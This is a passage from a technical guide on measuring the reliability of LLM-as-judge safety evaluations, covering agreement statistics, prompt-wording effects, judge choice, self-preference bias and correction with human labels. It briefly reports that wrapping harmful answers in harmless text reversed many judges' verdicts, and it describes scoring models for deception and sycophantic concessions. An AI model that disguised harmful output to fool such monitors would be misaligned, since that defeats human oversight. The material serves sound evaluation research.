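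Raw agreement is easy to achieve when violations are rare. If two judges each found two violations in 40 answers, and never the same ones, they would still agree on 90% of the answers. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement we would expect if the judges kept their rates but gave their verdicts independently. For judges A and B, $p_e = 0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.52$, so

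$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69.$$

By a common convention, this counts as substantial agreement, but the two rates differ by 15 points because all six changed verdicts go in the same direction. If judge B had instead dropped three of judge A's violations and added three others, both judges would report 30%. Agreement would still be 85%, and κ would be slightly lower, at 0.64. Neither agreement nor κ shows whether the changes cancel out, so an evaluator should count the changes in each direction separately.

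The direction of the changes also explains the reversal between models X and Y. If judge B again finds every violation that judge A finds, it adds six for model X and 13 for model Y. A prompt that added the same number for every target model would not change the ranking.

Some verdicts would have changed even if the judge's instructions had not. Repeat agreement is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge rescores the same answers under the same instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran five judge models three times each on the same material at temperature zero. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts differed between runs, depending on the model.

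On 40 answers, 6.8% is two or three changed verdicts. If noise alone had changed six verdicts, all six would go in the same direction only 3% of the time, because noise is as likely to add a violation as to remove one.

Apart from that noise, the 15-point gap is exact for these 40 answers. To generalise to other stories, we can compute a paired t interval, as we did when comparing target models. It runs from 3 to 27 points.

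### Twelve prompts for one judge model

Zhang re-scored six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Each model answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under each of Zhang's 12 prompts. Half the prompts told the judge to break an answer into separate claims and assess each one, while the other half asked for a single overall assessment. Half also gave the judge the role of a safety expert, while the rest used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request.

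| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing across all 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

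The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and framing, so the difference comes from the choice of words. One neutral prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and gave DeepSeek V3 a rate of 20.3%. Another began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", and gave 37.5%. That gap would be hard to predict from reading the prompts. The deliberate changes to structure and framing had smaller effects: on average, asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim check raised the rate by about 3 points, and neutral language raised it by 1.5.

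The swing can only grow as an evaluator tries more prompts, so it is a poor measure for comparing studies. For DeepSeek V3, the swing averages 10 points for two randomly chosen prompts and 16 points for three, and is 24 points for all 12. The standard deviation across prompts does not grow systematically with the number of prompts. For DeepSeek V3 it is 8.8 points, four times the standard error of 2.2 points that comes from having only 400 requests.

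Most of the variation comes from copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a protected work, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Across the six target models combined, the rate on these requests varied by 39.6 points. The next most sensitive category was misinformation, at 5.4 points, followed by chemical and biological weapons at 4.3, cybercrime at 3.5 and other illegal activity at 3.1. Without the copyright requests, the combined rate would have varied by at most about 3.5 points.

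Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition of harm may also contribute, since "actionable information" fits instructions for a weapon better than song lyrics. The judge found almost no harassment violations under any prompt, so the absence of any swing in that category is weak evidence that its verdicts would be stable on borderline answers.

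The ranking of the six target models was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.89 between prompts, which means that on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed places. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt.

Models with similar rates did change places when the judge's prompt changed. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts ranked two models in opposite orders of safety. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

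These percentages sound worse than they are, because a reversal is counted even if only one of the 12 prompts puts the two models in a different order. On the full set of requests, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two, with one tie. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 have a reversal rate of 51.5%, yet GPT-4.1's rate was never below MiniMax M2's on the full set.

The experiment has no human labels, so it cannot show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Each target model answered each request only once, and the intervals, such as 20.4 to 28.7 points for DeepSeek V3's swing, reflect only the choice of requests. A swing is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence.

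Zhang did not repeat any prompt to measure the judge's noise. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as noisy as the noisiest judge in Weng and colleagues' tests, scores from 12 runs of a single prompt on 400 answers would typically span about 3 points. Noise of that size could explain all of GPT-4.1's swing and most of MiniMax M2's, but very little of DeepSeek V3's.

### Separating wording from the judge's own noise

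In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured noise and wording together. (This Zhang is Wenbin Zhang, not the author of the HarmBench experiment.) They gave 25 judge models 880 items from four tasks, none of them about safety. The judges decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, or picked the better of two responses. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. For example, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and another asked whether it was "accurate".

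The effect of rewording is measured as the drop from repeat agreement, where the prompt stays the same, to agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on every statement when the prompt stayed the same and on 95.6% when the wording changed, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points for relevance, 4.5 for preference, 5.7 for factual accuracy and 18.1 for coherence.

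Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a loss of less than 2 points would not matter in practice. Seven of the 25 judges came from one developer, so they treated each developer's judges as a cluster, as we do with scenarios from one story. With that adjustment, only the losses for factual accuracy and coherence were clearly above 2 points.

Much of the drop for coherence came from its five-point scale, which allows a rating to change in more ways. Counting only whether a rating was 4 or above reduced the drop from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A safety judge that grades severity from 0 to 4, like the one Gautam and colleagues used, will therefore probably look less stable than a judge that answers yes or no. The yes-or-no judge's assessments may shift just as much without crossing its single threshold.

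Subtracting noise prevents an evaluator from blaming the wording for changes that would have happened anyway. But it can also hide a real effect when the judge is very noisy. Suppose a judge labels an answer a violation with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. The formula in *JudgeSense* implies that, for yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\text{expected cost in agreement} = \text{average of }(p-q)^2, \qquad \text{change in the rate} = \text{average of }(q-p).$$

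If a judge labelled every answer a violation with probability 50% under one wording and 60% under another, the violation rate would rise by 10 points. Agreement would fall by only 1 point, because the fall is the square of the change in probability (0.1² = 0.01). A judge without noise has probabilities of 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and every changed verdict counts in full.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues did not interpret results where repeat agreement was below 90%. They saw the problem when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that wraps a model for longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and did not allow control of the temperature. On the coherence task, repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, so the judge looked less sensitive to wording even though it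 had become less reliable. An evaluator should measure both quantities in the software that will run the real evaluation, and look at repeat agreement first.

A rewording test can also give misleading results if "yes" means opposite things in different prompts. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* partly because one prompt asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. A judge that answered both questions correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. The same would happen in a safety test if one prompt asked whether an answer was harmful and another asked whether it complied with the policy.

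Studies also need a rule for missing verdicts. One judge in the experiment refused about a quarter of the relevance items, which came from a medical collection, while other judges refused none. Refusals are a particular concern for safety judges because they often read harmful material. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as a disagreement but left out refusals, since a judge that refuses has given no verdict. They also reported how often rewording changed whether the judge answered.

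### Policies with the same meaning

Weng and colleagues applied a similar correction to safety judges. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy with six prohibitions. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. It changed the grammar, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three human annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six features, including scope, exceptions and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite entered the main analysis only if all three agreed that it preserved every feature.

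In the table, the extra changes are the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, minus the share that differed between identical runs.

| Judge model | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites (points) | Extra changes, exceptions moved (points) | Verdicts that change from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
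| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Without the correction for noise, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the least stable judges, although most of its changed verdicts would have changed even under the same instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the group, showed no changes beyond noise. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash rises from 7.6 to 26.6 points if each of the many replies that the software could not read counts as a changed verdict.

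DeepSeek-V3.2 was especially sensitive to the position of exceptions. In one case, an agent republished material from a public-health website, an action that humans had labeled safe. The judge also labeled it safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again when the policy was in the passive voice. When the policy used synonyms or put the exceptions first, the judge labeled the same action unsafe, citing the agent's failure to verify that it was authorized to use the material.

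Some readers might dispute whether the rewrites are equivalent. One replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", which a lawyer might not accept as equivalent, and Weng and colleagues concede that moving an exception to the front may give it more emphasis. But someone writing a policy might easily make either change without meaning to alter the rule, so the results are useful even if the rewrites aren't strictly equivalent.

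Borderline cases don't explain the effect either. Some records have two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Where the two labels agree, equivalent rewrites of the instructions still produced 2.7 to 6.5 points of extra changes in the four smaller judges.

The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that they fell on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. This share is harder to interpret because it includes noise. GPT-5.6 Sol's share is 31%, even though rewriting the policy changed no more of its verdicts than running the model again did.

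Irrelevant additions to the policy can also change the unsafe rate. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review dates, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, though these figures are not adjusted for noise. For GPT-5.4-mini, 16 of 200 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and five changed the other way, which raised the unsafe rate by 5.5 points. Such bureaucratic details may make a policy seem stricter.

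The most stable judge under one policy may not be the most stable under another, so evaluators have to run the test on the policy they intend to use instead of choosing a judge from the table alone. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second, differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest extra changes among the four smaller judges to the most, at 6.1 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6 points to 0.5.

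### Changes a judge should follow

A good judge's verdicts should stay the same when a word in its instructions is replaced with a synonym, but they should respond to a change in the definition of harm. That response has to be tested separately, because a judge that ignored its instructions entirely would pass any rewording test.

Weng and colleagues tested this by switching the judges from a strict policy to a lenient one. Both policies covered the same six prohibitions, but judges were to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict one and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. The switch changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts across the five judges (last column of the table), and all but one of these changes went from unsafe to safe.

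The verdicts moved in the right direction, but they may have moved too much. Human annotators had labelled some records the same way under a strict and a lenient standard, yet switching the judge's instructions still changed 30% to 68% of the four smaller judges' verdicts on those records. The comparison is rough because the annotators were not using these exact policies, but it suggests that a few phrases about doubt and severity can affect a verdict more than the facts of the case.

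*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem, that judges changed too few verdicts when the definition of safety changed. The study asked 13 judge models to classify user requests under different definitions. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of five sensitive subjects unsafe, including neutral questions such as where to find resources on self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under these definitions, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

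Removing the standard definition altogether changed the judges' accuracy against the human labels by at most 2 points. The judges seem to have learned a boundary in training that is close to the standard definition, and to apply it whatever the prompt contains. High agreement with the human labels would not reveal this, because the humans used much the same boundary.

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether the judges could follow instructions at all. They defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, and most judges applied this rule correctly. The exceptions were the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya, which got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the requests were dangerous in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport, and so should have counted as safe.

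In a further test, the researchers kept the definitions but removed every reference to safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2. When the definition changed, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the safety wording, though still fewer than they should have. This suggests that the judges could apply the new definitions, but that the words "safe" and "unsafe" shifted their verdicts back towards the boundary they had learned in training.

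The judges' instructions may explain why the two studies' results differ. The lenient policy mostly changed how to resolve doubt, whereas the definitions from Alloula and colleagues required judges to call harmless questions unsafe or discussions of self-harm safe, which goes directly against the judges' training. The studies also used different judges and material, so this explanation is only plausible.

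Giving judges facts helped more than giving them new definitions. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations taken from unrelated requests had little effect. A benchmark that relies on new slang or local knowledge could therefore include explanations in the judge's prompt.

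An evaluator who wants to test whether a judge follows a definition needs to know which verdicts should change. For the invented benchmark, they could write a definition that should reverse the verdict on six of the 40 answers, list those six before scoring, and count the changes among the six and among the other 34. A judge with the average response in the Cohere and Oxford study would change only about two of the 40 verdicts, and those might not be among the six.

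If the judge fails, the evaluator can try neutral class labels or a different judge model. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing that model, because Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition. They also warn that a more adaptable judge is more easily misled by incorrect information in its prompt.

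## Changing the judge model

Rewording the instructions tests how consistently one judge model applies them, but every verdict still comes from that model. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of harm, it may do so under all twelve of Zhang's prompts. An evaluator can test for this by rescoring the stored answers with a different model. Suppose now that judges A, B and C in the invented data are three different models with the same instructions. They find violations in 30%, 45% and 17.5% of model X's 40 answers.

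### What another judge model can show

The simplest explanation for different rates is that the judges use different thresholds. Two judges might rank the answers in the same order from mildest to worst, but the stricter one would flag everything the lenient one flags, and more. The invented counts fit this pattern, since judge C never flags more violations in a family than judge A, and judge A never flags more than judge B. If judges differ only in their thresholds, a more exact definition of a violation could settle much of their disagreement.

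If each judge flags answers that the other passes, they are responding to different things, and moving the threshold won't reconcile them.

A second judge can reveal the first judge's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so two judges may both miss a harm that neither has learned to recognise, and the evaluator will see them agree.

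A judge might also favour target models from its own developer. It may score writing that resembles its own more highly, or the developer may have trained both models towards the same idea of acceptable behaviour, so that the target avoids responses the judge would penalise. Rewording the prompt is unlikely to reveal this bias, because the judge stays the same.

### Three judges on the same transcripts

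The deception case study in *ASSERT* used three models as both targets and judges. Each target model had 120 conversations of up to six turns with a simulated user, and all three judges scored the same transcripts on the same ten criteria. The paper reports compliance rates, so the violation rates below are 100% minus those figures.

| Target model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
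|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

Changing the judge moved the rate by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 35 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47 for Grok 4.3. Repeating the measurement changed the rate much less. When the GPT-5.5 judge scored GPT-5.5's transcripts five more times, the rate stayed between 17% and 19%. Three fresh sets of conversations from the same scenarios gave rates of 13% to 18%. The researchers measured this variation for only one target and one judge, but other combinations would have to vary far more to explain changes of 35 or 47 points.

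No ranking of the three targets held under all three judges. The GPT-5.5 judge rated Claude Opus 4.7 18 points worse than GPT-5.5, while the Opus judge rated it 17 points better. The Grok judge put all three targets within 4 points, or about five transcripts, so its ranking is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did have a lower rate than Grok 4.3 under every judge, although the Grok judge separated them by only 2 points.

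Judges with similar overall rates can still disagree on many transcripts. On GPT-5.5's 120 transcripts, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges' overall rates differed by 2 points, but they gave different verdicts on 26 transcripts and both flagged only ten. A difference in threshold does not fully explain this, because each judge flagged about a dozen transcripts that the other passed. The Opus judge more often flagged small concessions under pressure from the user, while the GPT-5.5 judge more often flagged literal factual errors.

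The ten criteria didn't cause the disagreement. When the researchers removed them and asked for one overall judgement, each judge found violations in 16% of the transcripts, but the two still disagreed on 20 transcripts, including 15 they had disagreed on before.

Across all 360 transcripts, however, the judges' thresholds for flagging seem to matter a great deal. The GPT-5.5 judge flagged 125 transcripts, the Opus judge 68 and the Grok judge 11. When the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges flagged the same transcript, they mostly cited the same criteria, so they disagreed mainly about which transcripts were bad enough to flag. Telling the GPT-5.5 judge to flag only clear, direct evidence cut its flag rate for GPT-5.5 from 18% to below 10%, more than half of the way to the Grok judge's 5%.

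Changing the judge also changed where each target appeared weakest. All three targets did worst on materially false statements under the GPT-5.5 judge, and on giving way to pressure over several turns under the Grok judge. A developer who used only one of these judges might have focused on a fault that the other rated as minor.

### Combining judges and leaving one out

Many evaluators use a panel of judges, which requires a rule for combining their verdicts. If judges A, B and C differ only in threshold, counting any single flag gives model X judge B's rate of 45%, requiring all three gives judge C's 17.5%, and a majority vote gives judge A's 30%. Under the majority vote, the other two judges cost money without changing a verdict. A majority vote improves accuracy when judges make separate mistakes that the others can outvote, but it can't correct a misplaced threshold.

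A common check on a panel is to leave out one judge at a time and recompute the average. With $J$ judges whose rates average $\bar p$, removing judge $j$ changes the average by

$$\bar p_{(-j)} - \bar p = \frac{\bar p - p_j}{J-1}.$$

For model X, the three rates average 30.8%. Removing judge B lowers the average to 23.8%, and removing judge C raises it to 37.5%. Judge B's rate is 14.2 points above the average, but removing it moves the average by only half that much. With five judges, the average would move by a quarter as much as the judge's distance from it. A small change in the average therefore doesn't mean that individual judges agree closely, and a larger panel will usually pass this check more easily.

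*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) used the check in a test of how models respond to indirect expressions of distress and self-harm. Five target models answered 2,001 prompts as a peer supporter or a clinician. A panel of Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra judged whether each response was appropriate and contained every recommended behaviour, such as asking a follow-up question or offering support. Leaving out any one judge changed the share of fully satisfactory responses by at most 2.13 points.

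By the formula, a shift of 2.13 points means that the most unusual judge was about 4.3 points from the panel's average. The gap between the highest and lowest judge ranged from 0.5 to 7.8 points. In *ASSERT*, removing the Grok judge would move Grok 4.3's average by 12.8 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest judge for that model is 47 points. The judges in *VEILED-SH* therefore agreed more closely by either measure.

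The judges agreed partly because they were given a list of the behaviours that a good response should contain. Tan and colleagues asked three peer-support practitioners and three clinicians to label 30 cases, then built an automated profile of each person's preferences, which supplied the list for each prompt. Changing the profile affected the results much more than changing the judge. The share of satisfactory responses from GPT 5.6 Terra ranged from 64.8% to 90.5% across the peer-support profiles and from 37.0% to 77.7% across the clinician profiles. Part of this spread arose because some profiles listed more behaviours than others. Still, a benchmark with one fixed list would have made the judges look stable while hiding most of the disagreement about what a good response is.

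### When the choice of judge matters less

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts came from a simulated child in distress, and others from someone trying to harm a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 5. Before scoring, each judge saw four similar responses that parents or clinicians had labelled, two as acceptable and two as unacceptable. The benchmark weights the judges' scores by 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and counts a response as a failure if the weighted score is at least 1.7.

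Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The broad ranking stayed the same when the researchers weighted the judges equally and when they removed Opus 4.6, which carries most of the weight in the panel. It changed when they used only Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with the human labels.

This stability is partly due to the large gaps between the best and worst models, since no plausible change of judge would close a gap of 50 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 have failure rates of 31.9%, 33.1% and 33.6%, so their order means very little under any judge. The same is true of Grok and DeepSeek in *VEILED-SH*, where the MiniMax judge swapped them under several profiles and their averages were mostly within 2 points of each other.

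The gaps in *ASSERT* were also large, and one of them reversed, so large gaps can't be the whole explanation. The other two benchmarks gave judges more help with borderline cases, through a list of required behaviours or a set of labelled examples. The judges in *ASSERT* had detailed criteria, but they had to decide for themselves whether a misleading statement was material, over conversations of up to six turns. Breaking any one of the ten criteria counts as a violation, so a judge that is slightly stricter on each can report a much higher overall violation rate.

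*ASSERT* comes closest to a controlled comparison because it applied the same procedure to three more subjects. For one of them, whether a model infers sensitive facts about a user, changing the judge moved the rate by no more than about 6 points. The subject therefore matters even when the procedure stays the same. None of these studies varied the gap between targets, the amount of guidance and the subject separately, so an evaluator can't predict judge sensitivity from a benchmark's design alone and has to measure it.

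The rule for combining scores matters too. When the three judges in *CAREBench* scored without labelled examples, a rule that required two of them to give a score of at least 3 agreed only weakly with the human labels (κ = 0.36). A weighted average with a much lower threshold raised κ to 0.50, close to the 0.52 between two parents. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights and threshold to match human labels, which favours the weighted rule in this comparison, but the improvement shows how much a poor threshold can reduce agreement even when the judges stay the same.

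### Favour towards a judge's own developer

In the *ASSERT* table, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges each rated their own model safest. To test for favouritism, we need to account for some judges being stricter and some targets behaving worse. If these two effects simply added up, the GPT-5.5 judge would find violations in about 30% of GPT-5.5's transcripts, but it found them in 18%. The Opus judge would find them in 13% of Opus 4.7's transcripts, but it found them in 3%. The Grok judge is uninformative here because it found almost no violations in any target.

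These gaps are consistent with favouritism, but the case study has no human verdicts to check them against. The GPT-5.5 judge could be too lenient with GPT-5.5, too harsh on Claude Opus 4.7, or right about both.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment with 7,489 individual verdicts on five target models. Their logistic regression accounted for differences in strictness between judges and in failure rate between targets. After this adjustment, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and target came from the same developer, which would turn a failure rate of 30% into 23%. The very small p-value (2 × 10⁻⁹) probably overstates the certainty because the verdicts are not independent. Each prompt contributes about 15 verdicts, and three judges read each response.

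A bias of this size could easily reverse a close comparison, but it had little effect on the ranking in *CAREBench*. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate even though it was one of the judges, and Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate stayed low after its vote was removed.

The simplest protection, which Tan and colleagues used, is to choose judges from developers whose models aren't in the test. This prevents judges from scoring their own developers' models, but a judge may still have another role in the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, both generated the lists of recommended behaviours and scored the responses, so its assumptions could enter the results twice.

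### Agreement is not accuracy

Only comparison with human labels can show whether a judge is right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four small open-weight judges on 596 answers from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each answer, and by majority vote 45% of the answers were harmful. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's makers had trained for this task. The other three were general chat models given short instructions. The table gives the judges' violation and error rates, calculated from the results Gao reports.

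| Judge | Violation rate | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 99% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 99% | 57% |

The reported rate for the same answers could range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge model. The two Qwen judges flagged 50 and 18 answers, so they must have agreed on at least 89% of the set. Yet each missed more than four fifths of the harmful answers, so high agreement alone does not show that judges are accurate.

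A majority vote of the three chat models would have been further from the human rate of 45% than Phi-3.5-mini alone, which reported 36%. A majority requires at least one Qwen judge to flag the answer, and the Qwen judges together flagged at most 68 answers, so the vote would have reported a rate of 11% or less.

Gao's results show that some judges respond to the way an answer is presented. Adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful answer reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. The classifier was still vulnerable to an attack that used its internal weights. Sensitivity to presentation matters even when nobody is trying to fool the judge, because a target model that habitually surrounds harmful content with polite disclaimers could look safer than one that doesn't. The results don't show that trained classifiers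 are generally better judges than chat models, because Gao tested no frontier models, gave the chat models a single, untuned set of instructions, and tested the classifier on the data its makers had used to validate it.

The same classifier did much worse in a larger test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight target models. They submitted 100 HarmBench requests in five ways, from asking directly to automated attacks. On a balanced subset, where half the answers were harmful and so guessing would give 50% accuracy, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

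The four judges' average accuracy varied with the target model, the attack, the type of harm and the individual request. These factors interacted; for example, direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but not for Gemma. We therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on one target as on another, and a comparison between two targets may partly measure how hard their answers are to judge.

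The title overstates the result if we apply it to whole benchmarks. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the accuracy figures leave out most plain refusals, which are the easiest for automated judges to classify. Human raters considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong groups.)

That remainder can still decide the result. Some attacks make thousands of attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any one of them, so each attempt adds another chance for a false alarm to count as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after Schwinn and colleagues accounted for those errors.

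They also tested whether agreement among the four judges could stand in for human labels. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In a leave-one-judge-out test, one judge judged 54% of answers in the balanced set correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, its accuracy would have been about the same in both groups. A few of the shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. But the drop is large enough to suggest that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, which adding similar judges would not fix.

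Agreement between judges is more useful for choosing which answers people should review. Answers on which judges disagree are obvious candidates, but people also need to review some on which all the judges agree, because mistakes shared by every judge can be found only there.

### Ranking two target models under two judges

Judge A rates model X less safe than model Y, and judge B rates it safer. With differences paired by family, as before, the 95% intervals are:

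| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X minus Y, judge A | 10.0 | −2.6 to 22.6 |
| X minus Y, judge B | −7.5 | −16.2 to 1.2 |
| Judge A's difference minus judge B's | 17.5 | 3.5 to 31.5 |

Both of the first two intervals include zero, and they overlap. It would be easy to conclude that the judges are consistent and that the benchmark is simply too small to separate the models. The last row contradicts this. It measures the interaction between model and judge, which is how much the difference between two target models changes when the judge changes:

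$$(\hat p_{XA} - \hat p_{YA}) - (\hat p_{XB} - \hat p_{YB}) = (30 - 20) - (45 - 52.5) = 17.5.$$

The interaction is 40 points in families F2 and F7, 20 in F1, F3 and F4, and zero in the other three, which gives a standard error of 5.9 points. The data are too weak to show which model is safer, but they suggest that the answer depends on the judge.

The interaction, the difference between the two models' shifts, is the right quantity for a ranking because equal shifts cancel out. Switching to judge B raises model X's rate by 15 points and model Y's by 32.5, and the extra 17.5 points reverse the order. *ASSERT* recommends comparing the gap between two systems with the shift caused by changing the judge. That comparison is too strict when both rates move in the same direction and too lenient when they move in opposite directions. In that study, the interaction for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7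 is 35 points when the judge changes between GPT-5.5 and Opus.

An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. If one judge gives two models rates of 10% and 20%, and a stricter judge gives them 20% and 40%, the interaction is 10 points but the order is the same. An evaluator should therefore report the difference under each judge alongside the interaction. Averaging the judges' results instead would hide the disagreement between them. For models X and Y, the average difference is 1.25 points, which makes them look about equally safe even though neither judge rated them that way.

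With eight families, even the interaction is uncertain. It stays between 14.3 and 20 points when any one family is left out, so no single family is responsible for it. But the wild cluster bootstrap gives a p-value of 6.25%, while the t interval corresponds to about 2%. The bootstrap can't give a lower value when only five families show any interaction. The evidence that the judges disagree about the ranking is stronger than the evidence for either ranking, but it isn't conclusive.

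The family figures also show where to look for the cause. In both F2 and F7, judge B counts one more violation than judge A for model X and three more for model Y. Reading the 20 answers in those two families would show what judge B counts as a violation in model Y's answers, and whether a person would agree.

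## Correcting the rate with human labels

People could easily read all 40 answers from model X, and the evaluator could then report the human rate without correction. Arawjo recommends mixing human and automated verdicts only when the full set is too large or expensive to grade by hand. Even a small benchmark can reach that point, because evaluators rerun it on many target models and on each new version. People can then label a subset of the answers to show how often the judge errs. Evaluators can use these calibration labels to correct the violation rate in two main ways.

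### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. Let $\theta$ be the true violation rate, TPR the judge's true-positive rate and TNR its true-negative rate. The judge flags real violations at the rate TPR and other answers at the rate 1 − TNR, so its expected violation rate is

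$$p = \mathrm{TPR}\,\theta + (1-\mathrm{TNR})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \mathrm{TNR} - 1}{\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1}.$$

Suppose judge A catches 90% of real violations and passes 85% of the other answers. Its 30% rate for model X then corrects to 0.15/0.75, or 20%. In 40 answers with eight real violations, this judge would flag 12 on average, 7.2 of them correctly and 4.8 wrongly. A weaker judge that catches 70% of violations and passes 80% of the other answers would also flag 12 on average. Its 30% also corrects to 20% (0.10/0.50), but more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

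The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies the sampling error along with the rate. The family standard error of 14.1 points grows to 18.9 with the first judge and 28.3 with the second, even if we know both error rates exactly.

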